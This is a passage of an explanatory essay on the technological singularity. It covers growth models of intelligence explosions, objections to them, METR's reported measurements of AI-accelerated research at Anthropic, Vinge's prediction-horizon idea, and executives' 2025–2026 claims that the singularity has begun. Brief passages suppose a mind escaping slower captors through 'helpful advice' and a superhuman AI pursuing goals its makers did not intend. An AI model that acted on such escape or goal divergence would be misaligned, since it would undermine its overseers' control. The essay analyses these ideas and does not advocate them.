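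Solomonoff's own model was more gradual, since it let people buy artificial researchers a few at a time. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let R be annual spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when money buys more computing power. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff chose k so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, as he thought human researchers were doing. Combining the equations gives

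dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square of c makes this a form of the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster fitted to world population. Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R = 1, meaning that one year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. Spending a hundredth as much delays the singularity by only about 17 years because the feedback eventually accounts for most of the growth.

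Like later modellers, he took the infinity to mean that the equations were no longer valid. He still expected research capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he compared the effect on society to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper after the known technologies ran out.

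The simple series also leaves out the time needed to manufacture chips. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the eleventh doubling has to take about 17 hours. Designers who think a thousand times faster than people could perhaps finish a new design in that time, but somebody would still have to manufacture the chip.

### Why generation time matters

Ord formalized this difficulty as a theorem. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume continuous growth, in which every improvement immediately speeds up further research. Real feedback comes in cycles, because developers cannot use a new AI model for research until they have designed, trained and installed it. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time."

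Let Aₙ be the capability of the system after n trips, and let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip takes. Ord's theorem is that capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time, which is the first condition. The second condition is that the gains have no finite total, since otherwise A would stay below some limit. Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, because the times add up to four years and the speed doubles without end.

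If generation time has any lower limit above zero, the first condition fails. Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself every six months. It passes four billion after two and a half years, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A, which is faster growth than almost anything people normally write down. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The total time in the first example has no upper limit, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has none, but raising n to the power 1.01 is just enough to make the total time in the second finite.

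| Time for the nth trip | Effect of the nth trip | Time for a million trips | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | 14.4 units | Never |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n to A | 13.5 units | After about 100.6 units |

Only the loop with the tiny gains has a singularity. But after a million trips it has added about 14 to its starting capability, while the other loop's capability has grown to a number too long to write out. The loop without a singularity would be far more dramatic to live through. A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor measure of how disruptive an explosion would be.

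A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a singularity is coming, though many people would take it as a sign of one. Ord points out that if an index of capability rose by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, and continued in this way, it would outpace every exponential but never reach a singularity. Shrinking doubling times are not enough either, because they can shrink to zero while generation time stays the same.

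Ord doubts that generation times can come close to zero. The loops differ enormously in length. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, improving the way developers train models takes months, and rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower ones also advance. He sketches an explosion in four phases:

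1. Humans do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it, generation time falls towards machine speed, and the growth rate itself rises.
3. AI does all of it. Generation time can fall no further, so growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might set it. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

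### Models in which growth blows up more easily

Several economists and AI researchers have reached more explosive conclusions from a standard equation for research. Ord describes a 2026 version by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which begins with

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ determines how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth is slower than exponential. Once AI does all the research, however, a given stock of computers can run more artificial researchers as the software becomes more efficient. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

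dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

This reaches infinity in a finite time whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that better software adds to the research workforce faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

Li and colleagues illustrate their work with Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These values imply an explosion by a comfortable margin, but only because λ is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In the standard economic theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way and duplicate results. With λ at 1 and β at 1.01, growth is just short of exponential. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether large numbers of AI researchers help or hinder one another.

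With Chan's figures and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so the third takes 2.6 months and the tenth takes 12 days. If each improvement required a new three-month training run, Ord's objection would matter by the third doubling, because the continuous equation would then be too optimistic. Changes that do not require retraining could keep pace with the equation for longer. The two approaches can agree about the early part of an explosion, and Ord's result has little bearing on whether software efficiency could grow tenfold in a year.

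Li and colleagues added chance to the equation in October 2026. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises, and each multiplies capability by some factor. An explosion is certain above a threshold and impossible below it, and the threshold is the same as in the equation without chance. However, the model gives a range of possible dates for the explosion instead of a single date. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time that remains, so a forecast made near the explosion is as vague, relative to the time left, as one made at the beginning.

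Li and colleagues also calculated how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating improvements from steady ones. If every improvement adds 10 percent and λ and β have Chan's values, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements for a 5 percent chance of error, by which time capability has grown about sixteenfold. Their ideal observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the parameters in advance, whereas people outside an AI company see much less. In a separate version of the model, they added a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect. This removed the singularity, as Ord's theorem would lead one to expect, and left double exponential growth.

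### Objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent notion. But he gives five reasons to doubt the assumption that growth would stay fast through many orders of magnitude.

In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad first argues that such claims are extraordinary and need evidence to match. This is reasonable for Bostrom's model, but more modest claims need less evidence. Somebody who expects AI to make research five or ten times faster for a few years does not need to show that intelligence would grow to infinity.

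His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research. Productivity fell more steeply in drug discovery, from more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would hold back artificial researchers as well. The reply is that the models already include this difficulty as β. Chips kept improving at the same pace because research inputs grew quickly, and an AI that does its own research would automatically increase one of those inputs, labour. Whether labour would grow fast enough again depends on how λ compares with β.

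The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) applies similar reasoning to experiments. In Luuk's model, a more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test takes as long as before. A researcher who always recognises a productive hypothesis can be at most ten times faster than one who recognises it a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. In his simulations, a researcher who always chose correctly still needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital tests, which were a hundred times faster.

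Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for digital experiments, which make up much of AI research. But training a large model still takes months and a great deal of hardware, and researchers who think faster cannot run more experiments than their computers allow. These bottlenecks would limit the speed of research but would not keep it near today's speed, and Ord was already worried about the case where the limit is tenfold.

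Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Limits like these rule out endless growth, as almost everybody in the debate agrees, but they are little help in estimating how far above human ability the growth would stop.

Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. Ord observes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the steady rise in computers'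 ratings means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The rest of the objection remains a problem for anyone who expects intelligence itself to explode. It applies less to Davidson's model, where A measures efficiency and the explosion comes from running more researchers, who need not become more intelligent.

### Why a person cannot raise another person's IQ

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a simpler objection in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*. For Good's argument to apply to people, a person with an IQ of 300 would have to know how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350, and that second person would have to be able to raise another's to 400. Chiang sees no reason to believe that being intelligent includes knowing how to do this. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of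 them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier, or to make animals more intelligent.

The comparison works for brains, but AI researchers work on software. Developers routinely do things like copying a program, changing part of the copy, running it through a thousand tests overnight and keeping the best result, which nobody can do with a person. In Chalmers's terms, machine learning is an extendible method, while human reproduction and upbringing are not. People have produced a long series of AI models, each more capable than the last, without becoming more intelligent themselves. A machine with the same skills as these people could presumably continue the series, even if it did not know how to raise IQs.

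Chiang also argues that innovation comes from billions of people using better tools, so one brilliant individual, human or machine, makes little difference. He prefers to call the result a technological explosion. His argument weakens the case for a lone machine redesigning itself in a laboratory more than it weakens Solomonoff's picture, in which thousands of copies of a machine form their own research community. Chiang also points out that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives no reason to think anyone can build one, though he does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. He is right about Good's definition, so the case for an explosion has to come from evidence about what AI researchers, human and artificial, are achieving.

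### Measurements inside AI companies

The most important evidence so far concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there and published a report on 5 November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the report's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

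Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR investigated a speed-up in Anthropic's AI progress. METR had Anthropic's test scores for every model the company had built, including three internal ones better than anything it had released. Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

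Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure before publication, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission for access. Public evidence therefore supports the change in the slope better than the explanation for it, and even the slope comes from well-specified tests, which leave out much of what researchers do.

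Other figures support this. About six weeks earlier, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole of 2026. By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to a company report that Li and colleagues cite. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they contributed, and a model can save its users a great deal of coding without being able to invent a new research method.

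A doubled rate of progress would fit the early part of Ord's second phase, when AI takes over more of the research, but it would also fit a single large productivity gain from AI, after which progress continued at the new pace. An explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as each model helps to build the next. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

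Forecasters have nevertheless reacted by moving their predictions much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks progress towards what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

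The same update gives a probability of between 35 and 65 percent, depending on the author, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It gives higher odds that AI will soon beat people at AI research, which is all the loop requires. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. These forecasts add little independent evidence, since METR's estimate is the main reason for the change. A better test would be to repeat METR's measurement on the next few generations of models. Ord also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter.

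## The singularity as a limit to prediction

Vinge argued that the models people use to predict the future will fail once greater minds drive events, because those models assume that humans make the important decisions. His claim is about what happens after AI outperforms top experts, and forecasters can still estimate when that will be. Yudkowsky gives the strongest version of the argument, which is that no one could work out what a superhuman mind will do without being as intelligent as it is.

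Vinge first met the problem as a writer. After a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, he tried to write a similar one about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to Vinge's account, reproduced in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory. By 1993 Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers were running into the same "opaque wall across the future", which now seemed close, although they had once been able to set such stories millions of years ahead.

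### The black-hole analogy

Vinge's 1983 column compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. In 1998 he explained that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. Other writers prefer to compare it to the event horizon. *The Singularity is not what you think* (Dvorsky, 2008) defines the singularity as a "social event horizon", meaning only a blind spot in our predictions.

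These images describe different failures. General relativity breaks down at the centre of a black hole but still works at the event horizon, which only blocks the view from outside. Physicists can calculate what would happen to a traveller who crossed the horizon, at least until the traveller came close to the centre. People can likewise predict parts of next year without being able to observe it. Vinge's claim is about losing the ability to calculate, so the event horizon is the wrong image for it.

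A technological singularity also differs from an event horizon because people who lived through it could describe what they found, whereas nobody can report back from inside a black hole. Its boundary is not fixed either, since the point where prediction fails depends on who is predicting and what they want to know. But just as an outside observer who knows a black hole's mass, spin and charge can predict its pull on nearby objects without knowing anything else about the interior, someone might predict the effects of a superior mind without following its thoughts.

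### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. To show how much speed alone could achieve, he imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds the captors experienced. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

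To explain strong superhumanity, Vinge used the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. At a million times the normal rate, a thousand years of a dog's life would take less than nine hours, but Vinge doubted that they would add up to any human insight. He thought the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He likewise expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours in their basic workings. They might communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

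People could in principle follow the reasoning of a sped-up human mind step by step, though they would finish long after it had taken effect. If Vinge is right about better minds, extra time would not help people follow their reasoning. But his example of a sped-up dog mind shows only that some minds lack something speed cannot supply, not that human minds do.

### The debate of 1998

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects the 13 comments he received and Vinge's replies. Two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list, and part of it survives in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

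Vinge compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson objected that more capable minds are not always incomprehensible to less capable ones. Goldfish do not understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have language and general theories of computation and mind, so Hanson thought they could learn a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands.

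Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued that a person with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, so superhuman minds would differ from ours as a new computer differs from an old one. If so, strong superhumanity is only an extreme case of the weak kind. In practice the distinction might hardly matter, because nobody could use an explanation that takes a million years to read.

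Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to find plausible a more modest picture of superhuman minds, in which the self-aware part might be no deeper than a person but would draw on vast unconscious processes and seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. He argued that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

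Hanson found it hard to object to that. Nine days later he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because the milder claim has little content until someone specifies how much less understandable progress will be. The stricter claim, that we can know nothing about the world afterwards, is substantial, but even Vinge did not act on it. He thought that if the transition were gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. Nick Bostrom pointed out in his comment that if people were totally ignorant of what would follow, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

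### Predicting the winner but not the moves

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof of the stricter claim's premise, that nobody can consistently predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict it in this way.

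Chess is the standard example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and anyone who could always predict its next move could play at least as well by copying it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the game must be too complicated to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a person can learn the best moves and hold even a perfect opponent to a draw.

The proof has three limits. It rules out predicting every decision, but some can still be predicted, as when a weak player guesses that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, which is often right. It also assumes that people predict without help, but someone with a copy of a chess program can usually find its next move by running the copy. Most importantly, the proof applies to individual moves, not to the result of the game.

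Yudkowsky argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that one can predict the outcome of someone's actions without predicting the actions themselves. He knows too little chess to tell Kasparov's likely moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same move for both, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win a game between them. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the city.

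Arbital explains how someone can be sure of a chess game's result without being able to predict the moves. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the forecaster expects the same from both programs. But suppose the forecaster cannot recognize every blunder and gives blunders a total probability of 5 percent on each turn. RandomBlue will then blunder at least once in about 87 percent of forty-move games. Deep Blue will not blunder this often, because the 5 percent reflects the forecaster's ignorance, not how Deep Blue plays. An unexpected move is therefore good news for the opponent if RandomBlue made it, but bad news if Deep Blue did.

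### Which forecasts survive

Predicting Deep Blue's victory requires knowing its goal, its ability and the rules of the game. Outside chess, people may know none of these well. A superhuman mind might want something its makers did not intend, and it might succeed by using facts about the world that nobody has discovered. The chess example shows that we can know something about superior minds, but it is of little help when a mind's goals are unknown.

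Some forecasts need less information. Yampolskiy cites the argument that we understand chemistry well enough to predict that no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in Hanson's collection that physics and computer science can rule out many possibilities, though he was not sure that anyone could say much about future social and political institutions. Means can also be easier to predict than ends. Arbital suggests that a person who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity without knowing what the machine was for.

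Bostrom made more ambitious predictions. He expected a superintelligence to colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This assumes that it would want more resources, which would help it achieve many goals but not all. He also suggested that people could predict the long-term future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, since it would have the power to arrange the world to suit those values. That works only if the builders manage to give it their values. Even then, Bostrom admitted, it might be hard to work out which arrangement would best satisfy them, or to imagine what living in it would be like.

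Hal Finney, a contributor to the mailing-list debate, thought that even insects predict humans well enough for their purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches live successfully in our houses. But flying away from people does not help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs up its meadow. Simple predictions about more powerful beings can work for a long time and then fail completely when those beings do something new.

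Hanson later wrote an article about the economy after such a transition, which he thought might be as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Vinge praised the article's "spectacular insights" but added that weirdness "necessarily leaks into the latter part".

### Speed, superior intellect and complexity

Predictions about advanced technology can fail because change is too fast, even without superior minds. If a decade of change takes a year, a forecast goes out of date ten times sooner, even if people can understand every development once they have time to study it. Weak superhumanity would cause this kind of failure, as would the accelerating progress that Ulam described. Dvorsky attributes the blind spot both to rapid change and to machines far more powerful than the human mind, but rapid change could cause it without such machines.

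Ordinary complexity can also make prediction fail. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, although the atmosphere has no intelligence. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will behave in a given non-trivial way. The theorem already applies to the programs people write today, so it does not mark a special point in the future. Complex systems can also be predictable on a large scale when their details are not. Yampolskiy describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied simulated systems whose detailed behaviour cannot be predicted without running the simulation. For some of these systems, they found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour.

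Surprising behaviour is poor evidence of a superior mind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program can surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to explore, even if it is less capable than they are overall. Repeated success through unexpected actions is better evidence, but an observer can recognize it only by knowing what counts as success.

### Does the horizon recede?

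During the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is only the limit of what a person can foresee at a given time. As people advance, they can see further, so the singularity "will NEVER be reached". Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard it as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he doubted that the person who reached the other side would still be the same person. He compared the process to an embryo becoming a child, which nobody would describe as the embryo seeing further. Dvorsky accepts that the term is relative and expects people to replace it with a more descriptive one as the future becomes clearer.

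Lorrey's objection works against anyone who defines the singularity only as the point beyond which we cannot predict. It is weaker if the distance to that point shrinks. If competent forecasters could once predict fifty years ahead, then ten, then one, something important would have happened even though they never reached that horizon. Lorrey also assumes that the observers improve along with the technology. People who did not enhance their minds could find the horizon getting closer.

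A related objection is that people in every age have failed to foresee the next. Nobody in the tenth century could have predicted the twentieth, although the human brain barely changed in between. Sullivan went further and argued that the singularity had already happened, because of language, writing, money and law. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but companies build them. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought much the same and placed the singularity centuries earlier.

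These examples show that people can fail to foresee developments that don't involve superhuman minds. But failing to foresee something is different from being unable to understand it. A person from the tenth century could presumably learn how an aeroplane works after a few years of schooling. Vinge's stronger intuition is that no amount of schooling would let humans understand some products of strongly superhuman minds. That would be new, and past surprises neither support nor refute this part of his idea.

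### What would count as evidence

Skilled forecasters could test for a prediction limit by answering similar questions every year about events five years ahead. There would be evidence for a limit if their accuracy fell towards the level of guesswork, and fell fastest in fields where machines had overtaken people, but evidence against it if accuracy held steady in those fields. Forecasts a few months ahead would help to identify the cause, because they should stay reliable if the speed of change were the only problem. Researchers would also have to check whether people could understand the surprises after a thorough explanation.

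A few bad forecasts are weak evidence of a limit to human foresight. For example, the AI Futures Project's sharp revision of November 2026 came mainly from METR's measurements inside Anthropic. A shortage of public information explains that revision at least as well as a limit to foresight does.

In 1998 Vinge also said that a shift from conventional software engineering to less predictable, "biological" methods would suggest that the singularity was coming. Training neural networks fits that description fairly well. Lasting technological unemployment would be another sign. In 2005 Vinge listed signs that the singularity was not coming, such as failing software projects and weak demand for faster hardware. All these signs concern only whether superhuman intelligence is on its way, and it could still turn out to be fairly predictable.

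The prediction limit is the hardest of the three definitions to test. Economists can measure whether growth is speeding up, and AI companies can measure whether each model shortens the work on the next, but there is no comparable measure of what humans are unable to understand. If a machine produced an explanation that no person could follow, people would have to decide whether it was too deep for them, badly expressed or wrong. In chess, the result of the game settles the matter, but many questions about the future of society have no agreed way to judge an answer.

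## What people mean when they say the singularity has begun

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was very close. Most did not say which definition they were using. The claim can be true under one definition and false under another, and some of the experts who contradicted the executives may have disagreed with them only about what the word means.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

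In 2010 Sandberg sorted the uses of the term into nine meanings and named some proponents of each. The observations in the last column follow from his definitions, but he did not list them.

| Meaning | Some proponents | What we would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Technology growing exponentially or faster, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Flake | Better technology speeding up the development of new technology |
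| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | More intelligent systems producing still more intelligent ones in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | A mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Good forecasters failing because of rapid change or superhuman minds |
| Phase transition | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | A new form of organization, as when single cells first joined into bodies |
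| Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | Growing interconnection that raises both gains and instability, then a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Modis | Growth that has been speeding up starting to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Almost nobody | Some quantity on course to pass every bound by a definite date |

Sandberg says three of these ideas dominate the literature: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. They match Yudkowsky's three schools. Even people who use the same meaning may have different events in mind, since an intelligence explosion could happen inside one small group or across the whole economy, and at computer speed or over historical periods.

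### Which meanings imply which others

Progress must accelerate to become infinite, though acceleration alone does not guarantee that. An intelligence explosion is one kind of self-improving technology, and it produces superintelligence if the cycle of self-improvement runs for long enough and the gains spread to every field. Self-improving technology need not accelerate progress, because new ideas may get harder to find as fast as better tools help people find them. Progress cannot accelerate further after the inflexion point, so if Modis said "we are in the singularity", he would mean that progress was about to slow down.

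Technology can accelerate without superintelligence. Sandberg describes an economic model with a fixed number of human researchers, in which doubling both knowledge and equipment more than doubles the speed of discovery. In the model, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, even though nobody is more intelligent than people are today.

Superintelligence can also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg describes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Suppose that people range from 90 to 110 on some scale, and that a machine starts at 0 and gains 2 points a year. It stays below the least able person for 45 years, then passes everybody in the next ten. This steady progress would still look like a sudden leap, because people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Vinge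 similarly said that computers would probably be as smart as humans one day, "but only briefly".

A war or a financial crash can make the future unpredictable without either accelerating technology or superintelligence. This would not count as a prediction horizon under Sandberg's wording, because he names only rapid change and superhuman intelligence as causes. Someone who says the future has become impossible to foresee therefore still has to show what caused this.

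### The announcements

On 23 February 2025 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further that June in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Altman's evidence was more modest than that sentence. AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) reported that he accepted this was not the same as an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. According to AI News, he also admitted he did not know how far beyond the human level AI could go, but added that "we are about to find out".

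If "singularity" means self-improving technology, Altman was right, but such technology is very old. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that using tools to make better tools is "as old as the flint and iron age". If the word means an intelligence explosion, there was little sign of a takeoff in June 2025. Judging by METR's later measurements, the speed-up at Anthropic began around October of that year, although OpenAI's pace may have differed.

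Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more cautious. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that on 20 May 2026 he said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His claim is compatible with every meaning in the table, provided the singularity eventually happens. It is almost impossible to check, because "foothills" could mean any distance from the singularity.

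Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July 2026. He soon repeated the claim and gave a reason, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026): "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is true, but AI was already superhuman at chess in 1997, and superintelligence requires far more than beating people at many separate tasks. Some critics, such as Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, deny that people and machines can be ranked on the same scale.

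Altman's best-known statement came out on 25 July, in an interview on the podcast *Relentless*. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this to mean that AI can now improve itself.

Altman was partly right on that reading. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Shivam also describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 percent of the available gap in performance, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Axios observes that, in AI research generally, people still select the goals, validate the results and oversee the computers.

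New models have also been coming out faster. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next leading model and 73 days to reach the one after that. This would fit a shortening loop, but it is weak evidence because companies choose release dates and model names for commercial reasons. METR's November report on Anthropic supports Altman's claim better than anything he could have cited in public in July.

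Other meanings of "singularity" fit Altman's words less well. In July 2026, no AI system greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains, so superintelligence had not emerged. He is also unlikely to have meant a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, since in the same interview he predicted that the result would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts the gradual transition Altman describes with the unmistakable break Kurzweil expects. But Kurzweil also describes progress as a smooth curve, so the two differ less over its shape than over the date of the singularity, which Kurzweil still puts at 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that a gradual singularity is hard to refute because people can treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

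By December 2026 Altman was saying on *The a16z Show* that we are on the "eve of the singularity", VICE reports. Taken literally, this contradicts what he said in July. It is consistent with his 2025 essay, because a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. Altman probably does not intend anything so exact. All three statements make sense if he uses "singularity" loosely to mean AI becoming very capable very quickly.

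### The replies

When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether he thought the singularity had arrived, he said, "No, and nor does Altman." Russell pointed out that in June Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If the singularity begins when machines take over AI research, then by Altman's own forecast it is still in the future. Russell's argument does not show whether progress has started to accelerate. TechCentral (2026) credits the interview to *Forbes*, while Shivam credits *Business Insider*, which also interviewed several of the other critics.

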